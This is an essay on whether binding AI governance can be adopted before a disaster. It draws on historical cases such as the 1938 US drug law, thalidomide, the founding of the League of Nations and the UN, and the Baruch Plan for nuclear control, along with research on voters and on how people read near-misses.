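# Can binding AI governance be adopted before a catastrophe?

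## How disasters produce rules, and why foresight seldom does

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, technical standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it so far requires little of anyone. Analysts at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, observe that existing efforts are mostly limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few aim to constrain the most capable systems or their military use. Many people who follow the subject expect this to change only after a disaster. International regimes, the Chatham House analysts write, "have rarely emerged from foresight alone". Governments founded the United Nations after a world war, and they wrote much of their drug, nuclear and banking law in response to poisonings, reactor meltdowns and financial crashes.

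For many AI harms, waiting for a disaster before making rules is grim but bearable. People suffer, and legislators then write the rule they should have written earlier. Waiting is much less bearable when the danger is a person using AI to seize or keep power unlawfully, rather than a malfunction. Anyone who has wanted to do this has needed large numbers of people to go along, and some of those people refuse, stall or leak. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police officers, censors and clerks, and did exactly what their controllers told them, would remove much of that resistance. Courts, auditors, legislatures and voters can restrain the controller of such systems only while they still have more power than the controller does. If the disaster that would justify the checks is somebody becoming too strong to check, it will be too late to legislate afterward. A smaller or different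 disaster might come first and make legislation possible. The historical record offers some evidence on whether anyone can count on that, and on whether governments ever bind themselves without a disaster.

Binding governance means rules that carry a legal duty and a consequence for breach, whether in a treaty, a statute or a constitution. It does not include pledges or guidelines. Gene editing shows why the distinction matters. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts that scientists broadly agreed nobody should yet edit heritable human genes, but no binding rule backed the agreement, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. China later made the act a crime.

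A galvanizing catastrophe is a disaster severe and visible enough to make previously blocked rules politically possible. A near-miss reveals a danger but causes little of the harm it could have caused. In debates about AI, either one is usually called a warning shot if the world survives it and it makes a larger future danger credible. An anticipatory agreement is a rule that governments adopt before the harm it addresses has occurred on a large scale. Entrenchment means making a rule hard to repeal, for example by requiring a supermajority, placing the rule in a constitution or treaty, or assigning a lasting body to defend it. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months.

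### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard account of why governments act when they do comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policy-making as three mostly separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises them. In the problem stream, policymakers recognise that a situation needs their attention, often because of a major event. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals, and the strong ones are thorough, technically workable and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood.

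The streams move on separate timetables, so experts can spend a decade refining a proposal that no minister wants, or a frightened public can demand action before anyone has drafted a proposal. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide, a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to push for the change, and The Option Space, a newsletter that applies the framework to AI, stresses the role of "policy entrepreneurs", people or groups who have a solution ready and are waiting for the moment to press it.

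A disaster can help get legislation passed, but people still have to draft it. The disaster makes the problem undeniable and changes the mood. Chatham House adds that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the vetoes of those who would otherwise block them.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw public and official attention to a problem at the same time. In *After Disaster*, he traced the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that some changed the political agenda and eventually policy, but in many cases attention faded and no new law followed. Birkland therefore writes of "potential" focusing events, since nobody can tell when a disaster strikes whether it will have any political effect. A later survey, Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting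 and the Policy Process*, adds that such events work differently at different times and in different fields. At best, they open a period of intense discussion in which policy might change.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars of regulation now treat it as a commonplace that new statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They trace this "tragedy narrative" back several decades, as a rival to the theory that industries capture regulation for their own benefit. Lists of laws and the disasters behind them can overstate the link, partly because of how the cases are selected. A historian who starts from a famous statute and looks backwards will nearly always find some scandal, because scandals are frequent, and will miss the disasters that led to no law. Birkland started from the events and looked forwards, and found a considerably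 weaker link.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

The case Carpenter and Sin studied shows the mechanism best because its dates are clear.

In the early 1930s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced a 1906 statute that allowed companies to sell new medicines without testing whether they were poisonous. Rexford Tugwell, assistant secretary of agriculture, obtained President Roosevelt's approval to replace the statute. A small group of officials and outside lawyers began drafting a bill in March 1933. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it on 12 June and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand. Cavers, one of the outside lawyers, describes what followed as "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

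The bill sat in Congress for five years. The industries it touched sold about ten billion dollars' worth of goods a year and had firms in practically every congressional district. Newspapers and magazines, which earned part of their income from advertising those goods, mostly ignored it. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Roosevelt sent Congress a single message in its favour and gave other laws priority. There was ample evidence of harm. FDA staff had assembled an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter named the Chamber of Horrors. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. The delay was a failure to act on a known danger, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center distinguishes from a failure to detect one.

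*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) gives a detailed account of the elixir, a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Doctors gave sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the first of 633 shipments went out in early September. By 11 October doctors in Tulsa were reporting deaths.

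The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the elixir, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made and distributed. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number at 105. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the rest only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority over it.

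Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports.

Cavers, who was there, thought that some new law looked likely at almost every point in the five years, and that the fight was over its contents. The industries feared that defeating the legislation outright would convince consumers they had something to hide, so they worked for a statute narrow enough to change little. If he was right, Congress would probably still have passed an act without the deaths, but a weaker one and perhaps somewhat later.

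The elixir's larger effect may have been on the text of the law. The drafters of 1933 were told to keep the FDA as a policing body that detected violations after the event, and Cavers judged that a general licensing system would have been better for consumers but politically impracticable. Most of the law still came from the existing draft. But after the elixir, Congress added the section people now remember, which came close to licensing by requiring manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

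Accounts differ on how the pressure reached Congress. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits a public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and propelling the bill. Cavers says the general public hardly knew the bill existed, and reports that five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. The two accounts can both be right, because people can be horrified by a medicine without following a bill. Legislators who had been comfortable delaying the bill were probably less so once children had died.

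The rule lasted through the Act's most famous test, and in 1981 Ballentine, an FDA staff writer, still described the Act as the basis of the agency's work.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative sold widely in Europe and elsewhere from the late 1950s. Taken during pregnancy, it caused severe limb malformations, and more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with them. In the United States, the manufacturer needed the FDA's approval under the new-drug section of 1938, and Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, refused it.

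Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing. His bill was losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide's effects to revive it. On 15 July the *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, 87 days later.

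This was a near-miss for the United States, though it did more harm there than the headline suggested. The company had given some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients had taken them. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected American births at about 17. The story of an averted disaster moved Congress in under three months, surely because the disaster had happened elsewhere and American readers did not have to imagine the harm. It would have been much harder to legislate after a near-miss with no victims anywhere.

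The law's main new requirement addressed a different problem from the one that led to its passage. Drug companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and an FDA interview for the *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that they now also had to provide substantial evidence that it worked. Thalidomide was dangerous, and the existing safety requirement had just kept it out of American pharmacies. Kefauver already had a bill about the conduct of drug companies, and the birth defects caused by thalidomide created an opportunity to pass it.

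That is encouraging for anyone who wants checks on those who control powerful AI, because a proposal can be adopted after an event it wasn't designed to address. It is also a reason for caution, because other people will have proposals ready too. Chatham House judges that crises often produce some kind of governance but have not reliably produced good governance.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on why elected governments don't do more to prevent disasters, even when prevention costs much less than recovery, comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal disaster spending, disaster damage, and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for the 3,141 counties of the United States (excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county). They divided the spending into relief,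 such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They then tested whether the president's party gained votes in a county when either kind of spending rose there. Their method compares each county with itself over time and removes nationwide shifts in each election, so a county's usual partisan leaning cannot produce the result.

Disaster relief won votes for the incumbent party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no effect on votes distinguishable from zero. Politicians seem to have understood this. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending also did not rise significantly in counties that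 had suffered more damage.

The waste from underspending on disaster preparedness looks large. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the rise saved about $49 million at a cost of $6.7 million, or about $7.37 per dollar spent. Projects such as levees keep preventing damage after that cycle, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings, discounting them by 4% a year and assuming that the projects lose 6% of their value a year. This raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar. The figure is an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project would probably return less.

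Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, earned the president's party no more votes than preparedness spending did. On this evidence, voters overlook preparedness because it seldom involves payments to individuals. Impatience explains the pattern less well, since voters ignored preparedness projects even when work began and finished within one presidential term.

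A law that restrains whoever controls powerful AI would be an extreme case of a collective good, because everyone would benefit a little, nobody would receive a payment, and nothing visible would happen if it worked. The parallel has limits, because these data cover public spending and presidential votes, and a statute can pass without winning anyone an election. Cavers's history suggests as much, since the 1938 Act became law while most voters were unaware of it. Some evidence also suggests that voters' indifference can be changed. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in the journal *Political Behavior* that examined both personal exposure to disasters and knowledge of policy. The study attributed opposition to preparedness to a lack of information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of first-hand experience. If that is right,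 people can come to support preparedness without living through a disaster, but somebody has to explain its advantages to them.

### How people read a narrow escape

People may fail to learn from near-misses, which could otherwise teach the lesson of a disaster with far fewer deaths. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that near-misses can wrongly lower people's sense of a risk. They define a near-miss a little more narrowly than the usage above, as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not because of good luck. They studied practical decisions, such as whether to buy flood insurance or leave ahead of a hurricane, and found that people who had experienced a near-miss took less protective action. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce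 Sense of Security* (2011) reports the same pattern among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

The effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. In *Close encounters*, a summary of the research, Dillon calls this a "resilient" near-miss, in which people conclude that a house is sound because it is still standing. People who saw the same sort of event as a disaster that almost happened, a "vulnerable" near-miss, were more likely to take precautions. Information about harm led people toward this second view. In a later experiment with a hurricane threat, people who heard about an earlier near-miss without bad consequences were less likely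 to protect themselves than people who heard about no near-miss or about one with some salient damage.

Dillon thinks people change how bad they imagine the outcome would be, but keep about the same estimate of its likelihood. If so, a campaigner who gives complacent people better probabilities isn't addressing the reason they are complacent.

Thalidomide could have been taken as evidence either that existing drug rules worked or that they needed strengthening. On its face, the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market" supported the first reading, and a senator from a drug-making state might have argued that no new rules were needed. But readers also knew that the drug had injured thousands of children abroad and that American doctors had been giving out the tablets. The AI incidents of 2026 are open to the same two readings, but they did not injure thousands of children.

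It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to politics. Most of them asked individuals about hypothetical storms, and in real storms a false alarm does not always lead people to discount the next warning. Dillon cites a study of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996, where Hurricane Bertha threatened the coast but struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm had only a minor effect on people's decisions about whether to leave. The researchers also had not tested how a group decides when some members see a near-miss as proof of safety and others see it as a narrow escape, which is roughly the position of a legislature.

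## The League of Nations and the United Nations

Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, each time to prevent another war. This is the best evidence for the view that states build international order after a catastrophe rather than a near miss. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) identifies 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as the turning points at which states rebuilt the basic rules of international politics, each time after a major war. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) recounts that John F. Kennedy, who covered the UN's founding conference as a young reporter, thought countries would not give up sovereignty until people were so horrified by war that they would do anything to avoid another.

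The two peace conferences at The Hague make a useful comparison, because no great war preceded them. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first, in 1899, chiefly to limit armaments. Half of the Russian programme proposed freezing the size and budgets of armed forces and banning weapons more advanced than those in use, and the other half proposed codifying the laws of war. According to the encyclopedia article *Hague Conferences*, the laws of war dominated the discussion, and none of the participants, including Russia, wanted to take concrete steps on arms. The 26 governments that came in 1899 and the 44 that came in 1907 agreed on rules for conducting wars and set up a Permanent Court of Arbitration. The main convention let any signatory withdraw on a year's notice.

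Foresight did produce some law, since governments at peace accepted rules about how to fight. They would not accept limits on their military strength, which are closer to what a check on powerful AI would require. But two conferences are weak evidence for a general rule, and the League's failure soon showed that a great war did not guarantee success either.

### The League and the Kellogg-Briand Pact

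President Woodrow Wilson entered the 1919 peace negotiations with plans already prepared. He had commissioned the Inquiry, a group of about 150 scholars, to work on postwar borders and a league of nations, as van der Merwe and Hadshar describe in a short research note on the UN Charter as a precedent for AI agreements. The war made governments willing to negotiate over the idea of a league.

The Covenant of the League of Nations, which formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, combined two rules that worked badly together. Article X obliged members to protect one another's territory and independence against attack. Article V required every member present to agree to nearly all decisions, and the League had 58 members at its peak. James observes that the obligations offended nationalists even though, in practice, vetoes prevented collective action.

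Opponents in the US Senate based their argument on Article X, which Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned would usurp Congress's power to declare war. Most Republican senators were willing to accept the Covenant with an attached statement that Congress could require the country to withdraw, but Wilson refused. The treaty won a majority but fell short of the two-thirds it needed. Even after a war that had killed millions of people and ended less than two years earlier, too few senators would accept an open-ended duty to defend other countries.

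The League settled some smaller disputes, including one between Finland and Sweden, but it failed when the aggressor was strong. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion, and left the League. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and faced sanctions but no military response. The National WWII Museum notes that the League had no coercive powers of its own and that the Soviet Union did not join until 1934.

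In 1928, governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of policy. The pact created a legal duty but set no penalty for breaching it, and binding governance needs both. Japan signed it and invaded Manchuria three years later. The pact did not prevent the Second World War, but it helped lawyers argue afterward that wars of aggression had been outlawed.

### Drafting while the war went on

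Governments designed most of the United Nations during the Second World War, and American officials began before their own country was fighting. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* traces the earliest American work to an advisory committee set up on 27 December 1939, less than four months after the war began in Europe. In August 1941, before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt and Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of war aims whose eighth paragraph looked forward to a "wider and permanent system of general security".

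Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, led the American drafting. A special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months from early 1942 and gave Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. Van der Merwe and Hadshar find that by the end of that year the draft had all the basics of the eventual Charter: an assembly of all members, a small council on which the strongest states held vetoes, a secretariat and a court.

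In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference agreed on the institutions that became the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. From August to October, American, British, Soviet and Chinese delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, and drafted a text for the United Nations in the form of a treaty. The one large gap was the Security Council's voting rules, which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled at Yalta in February 1945. When delegates of fifty countries met in San Francisco that April, they had a nearly complete document to debate.

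The planners wanted the conference to open before the war ended, because they feared that once peace came, countries would lose interest in world affairs and turn to rebuilding their own cities. They seem to have been right. Germany surrendered two weeks into the conference, and several senior diplomats soon went home. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* similarly recommends preparing early for artificial general intelligence (AGI), in case political sentiment changes suddenly and leaders move quickly to set up an international project.

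Public demand also had to be built. In December 1944, three years after Pearl Harbor, only 43% of Americans had heard of Dumbarton Oaks. The State Department mailed the text of the proposals to more than 1.25 million people, and private groups distributed hundreds of thousands more copies. By March 1945, 60% had heard of Dumbarton Oaks. Support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60% after Roosevelt's State of the Union address in January to 80% after Yalta. The polls cannot separate the effect of the campaign from that of approaching victory, but they suggest that five years of world war were not enough on their own to make most Americans follow plans for a new world organisation.

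The war's contribution to the United Nations was mostly political. It removed the states most likely to object, since only countries that had declared war on the Axis by March 1945 were eligible for an invitation to the San Francisco conference. It left the United States much stronger than its allies and gave the main powers several years' practice working together. It also discredited American isolationism. Roosevelt secured resolutions from both houses of Congress in 1943 supporting an international organisation, and he put prominent Republicans in the American delegation, which Wilson had failed to do in Paris. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

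The atomic bomb played no part in the adoption of the UN Charter. Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test and six weeks before Hiroshima, and the US Senate voted on it before the public knew the bomb existed. The Charter does not mention atomic weapons, which governments tried to control separately, beginning with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. The Second World War had led governments to write rules to prevent another such war, but within weeks of signing they faced a new danger that those rules did not address.

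### What the veto shows about binding the strongest

The League had given almost every member a veto, whereas the UN Charter gave a veto only to the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France). The Charter also made the Council's decisions binding on all UN members and allowed it to order sanctions and military action. On paper, this was a kind of binding governance that the League never had.

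James shows that the political leaders of all the major powers wanted a veto, contrary to the popular account that Stalin insisted on it and the democracies gave in. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. American and British officials at first favoured abstention and the Soviets rejected it. But by January 1945 Roosevelt was worrying about what would happen if a quarrel between the United States and Mexico reached the Council and the United States had no vote. Under the Yalta compromise, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member can veto the use of force or sanctions against itself. Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without the veto.

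Smaller countries fought the veto in San Francisco. Herbert Evatt of Australia said he could accept a veto over military action, because the big powers would carry the burden, but not over discussion. He and his allies won on discussion after an American envoy raised the matter in Moscow with Stalin, who called it insignificant. They lost on everything else. Senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates and said they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

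Some details could easily have been different. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and Roosevelt for a time wanted Brazil to have one. But a Charter without vetoes for the United States and the Soviet Union is hard to imagine, and van der Merwe and Hadshar judge that some veto was close to inevitable.

The veto explains a good deal about why the United Nations outlived the League. Japan, Germany and Italy walked out of the League, and its members expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The permanent members of the Security Council have never had much reason to leave the United Nations, because it cannot act against them. The veto also explains why the United Nations so often fails to act. A serious defence of the veto is that enforcing a resolution against a nuclear power could start the war the Charter exists to prevent. Still, even after a war that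 killed tens of millions of people, the strongest governments accepted only an institution that could enforce limits on other countries, not on themselves.

The UN Charter also entrenches the veto. Amending the Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any permanent member can block a change to its own veto. Governments have amended the Charter only five times, all between 1965 and 1973, to accommodate a larger membership. If governments write lasting AI rules straight after a disaster, entrenchment would protect any exemptions in those rules just as well as the restraints.

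### Victory or suffering

Ikenberry offers the best-known explanation of why a dominant state would accept limits. A state that wins a major war gains what he calls a windfall of power. It can use this to dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to themselves, or try to build a lasting order. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they will not willingly join an order unless the leader reassures them. The leader therefore ties itself to institutions that make its behaviour more predictable and give the others some say, which assures them that losing one dispute will not mean losing everything. In return, they accept rules that suit the leader and can stay in place after its lead has shrunk. By giving up some gains now, the leader "locks in" a favourable position and larger gains later.

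In Ikenberry's theory, how far this goes depends on the gap in power after the war and on whether the states are democracies, not on the amount of suffering. A bigger gap gives the leader more to trade and the others more to fear, and Ikenberry considers democracies' commitments more credible.

Comparing 1919 with 1945 mostly supports leaving revulsion at war out of the explanation for the different outcomes, because it was intense both times. The United States was in a far stronger position in 1945, and its leaders handled the Senate better. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919 and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. *Pushing Restraint*, a review of Ikenberry's book by the historian J.M. Roberts (2001), adds a material reason. Demobilisation dissolved American military power almost overnight, when discussion of the peace treaties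 had hardly begun, so the United States had much less to bargain with than the label "leading" state suggests.

A victory without a catastrophe would be a cleaner test. The end of the Cold War, one of Ikenberry's cases, comes close, because the United States gained an enormous advantage without a great war. But the Western powers mainly kept the institutions they already had. This fits his claim that such institutions last, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would have founded them without a catastrophe. In the cases where states did found new institutions, victory and suffering came together, so nobody can fully separate their effects. Victory determined which states' planners drafted the new institutions, and suffering probably made senators and voters at home willing to accept the drafts.

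With AI, a disaster and the windfall of power that Ikenberry describes might not occur together. A disaster might harm many countries and leave no government strong or trusted enough to organise a settlement. Or a government or company might pull far ahead in AI without any disaster, and would then face the same choice between dominating, withdrawing and accepting limits.

### Whether the institutions did the work

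Several scholars doubt that the institutions of 1945 restrained anyone much. The political scientist Randall Schweller praised Ikenberry's book as a first step, but in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* he was sceptical of its central idea of "binding institutions". The most detailed attack is the historian Trachtenberg's *The "Rules-Based International Order"* (2025), which argues that American leaders did not set out to build a liberal order. In May 1942 Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister that four "policemen" should keep their weapons and every other country should disarm. The policemen could blockade a nation that threatened the peace and, if it still resisted, bomb it. The Security Council retains some of this plan for the strong to supervise the weak.

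Trachtenberg also notes that the United Nations could work only if the major powers were united, and by 1946 they clearly were not. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) mattered far more. Western governments founded it in 1949 because they feared a Soviet attack that had not happened, so it was closer to an agreement made in anticipation of a catastrophe than to a response to one. Trachtenberg attributes the eventual peace between the blocs to an understanding with the Soviet Union based on respect for its power and interests.

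Roberts objects to Ikenberry's choice of cases. The European powers managed the decline of the Ottoman Empire for about half a century without a major war, partly through congresses in 1856 and 1878 that Ikenberry leaves out. A list of great postwar settlements has the same selection problem as a list of famous statutes. Both congresses followed wars, though much smaller ones, so they are stronger evidence against the need for devastation than against the need for a shock.

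Trachtenberg accepts that NATO made the American commitment to Europe more solid, but he does not think it limited American freedom of action. His strongest evidence comes from two episodes. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the United States consulted Britain and France about what to do if the Soviets cut off access to the city, but it was prepared to act without them and kept a separate military command in Europe for that purpose. In late 1950, by contrast, the United States pressed for the rapid rearmament of West Germany and threatened to withhold combat troops if the Europeans refused. They refused, and the United States changed course. The West German government played the key part in this, although West Germany was not yet a member of NATO or even an independent state.

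The Americans gave way because they needed European cooperation to build a counterweight to Soviet power in Europe. If Trachtenberg is right, a leading state keeps to limits mainly while it needs something that others can withhold. A government whose AI systems could replace its allies' soldiers and workers would need much less from those allies, so a charter it had signed earlier would probably restrain it less.

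## Nuclear controls from the Baruch Plan to Chernobyl

In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb had been tested, seven scientists at the University of Chicago finished a secret memorandum on the weapon. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and the physicist James Franck chaired the group. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the government that secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most. Physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, so it would probably find uranium in its own territory. They wrote that without an effective international agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon.

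Other scientists had reached similar conclusions earlier. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers to the US government, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

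These were good forecasts. Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and had far more influence than the Chicago scientists, thought the Soviets would first need a revolution in extracting uranium from poor ores.

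The Chicago group also expected a catastrophe to make agreement harder. If the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, they argued, other countries would be horrified and would not trust a later American proposal to abolish the weapon. They recommended exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of foreign representatives, so that the United States could say it had the weapon but had not used it. If leaders thought an agreement unlikely, the scientists advised against even a demonstration, because it would start the arms race sooner. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers were not persuaded, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

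The bombings made many Americans willing to consider giving up the weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe find that fear of the bomb, together with disgust at the war, won serious support for proposals that would normally have looked naive. But the bombings also made Stalin more determined to have the bomb, and that same month he launched a crash programme to build one.

### Ownership instead of inspection

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The US State Department asked five consultants to write a proposal for the United States to bring to it. They were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company; and three business executives. They first met on 23 January 1946 and finished in about seven weeks. The result is known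 as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee supervised the work.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check would not work. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so a government could get most of the way to a weapon legally, with only its promise to stop it going further. Inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, but an agency that only policed other people's work would fall behind the science and struggle to recruit. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating,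 which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry. It would control the world's uranium and run every plant that made material usable in bombs, while countries could operate research reactors and produce medical isotopes under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any country caught running an enrichment plant would be in breach, whatever it planned to do with the product. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be left far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

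The consultants stressed that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The scheme depended on this fact, because an agency that controlled uranium would control everything made from it. On a smaller point, the consultants were wrong to believe that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch accepted most of it and added fixed penalties for violations. His speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists the offences, among them possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and obstructing the Authority. The Security Council veto could have blocked such a penalty, so Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country which seized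 one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate about how to respond. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over what it knew.

On paper, the Baruch Plan was fully binding, and it applied to the strongest states as well as the weak ones. It went much further than the UN Charter, which was barely a year old.

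### Dead by early 1947

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each country would set penalties in its own law, and the veto would stay.

Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their ore. Baruch was asking them to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue.

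In public the two sides argued mostly about the veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this argument was a waste of effort, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and suspect that Baruch had emphasized it so much that he could no longer compromise.

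The UN commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the vote as a triumph for the American plan, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union had prepared for this a year earlier by insisting that the commission answer to the Council on security matters. The plan had failed by early 1947, within eighteen months of Hiroshima.

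The Baruch Plan probably never had much chance. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that he followed the talks closely. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, which looked like a real concession. But his bomb programme was already more than a year old, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans conceded nothing of substance either. They were demobilising quickly, feared the Soviet army in Europe, and saw the bomb as making up for their shrinking forces.

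Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined: several causes would each have been enough. One was a recurring problem in arms control. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that Stalin thought Soviet safety depended on, and any inspection he could tolerate would have left the Americans unsure whether the Soviets were complying. Another was complacency, because many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and so did not much fear an arms race.

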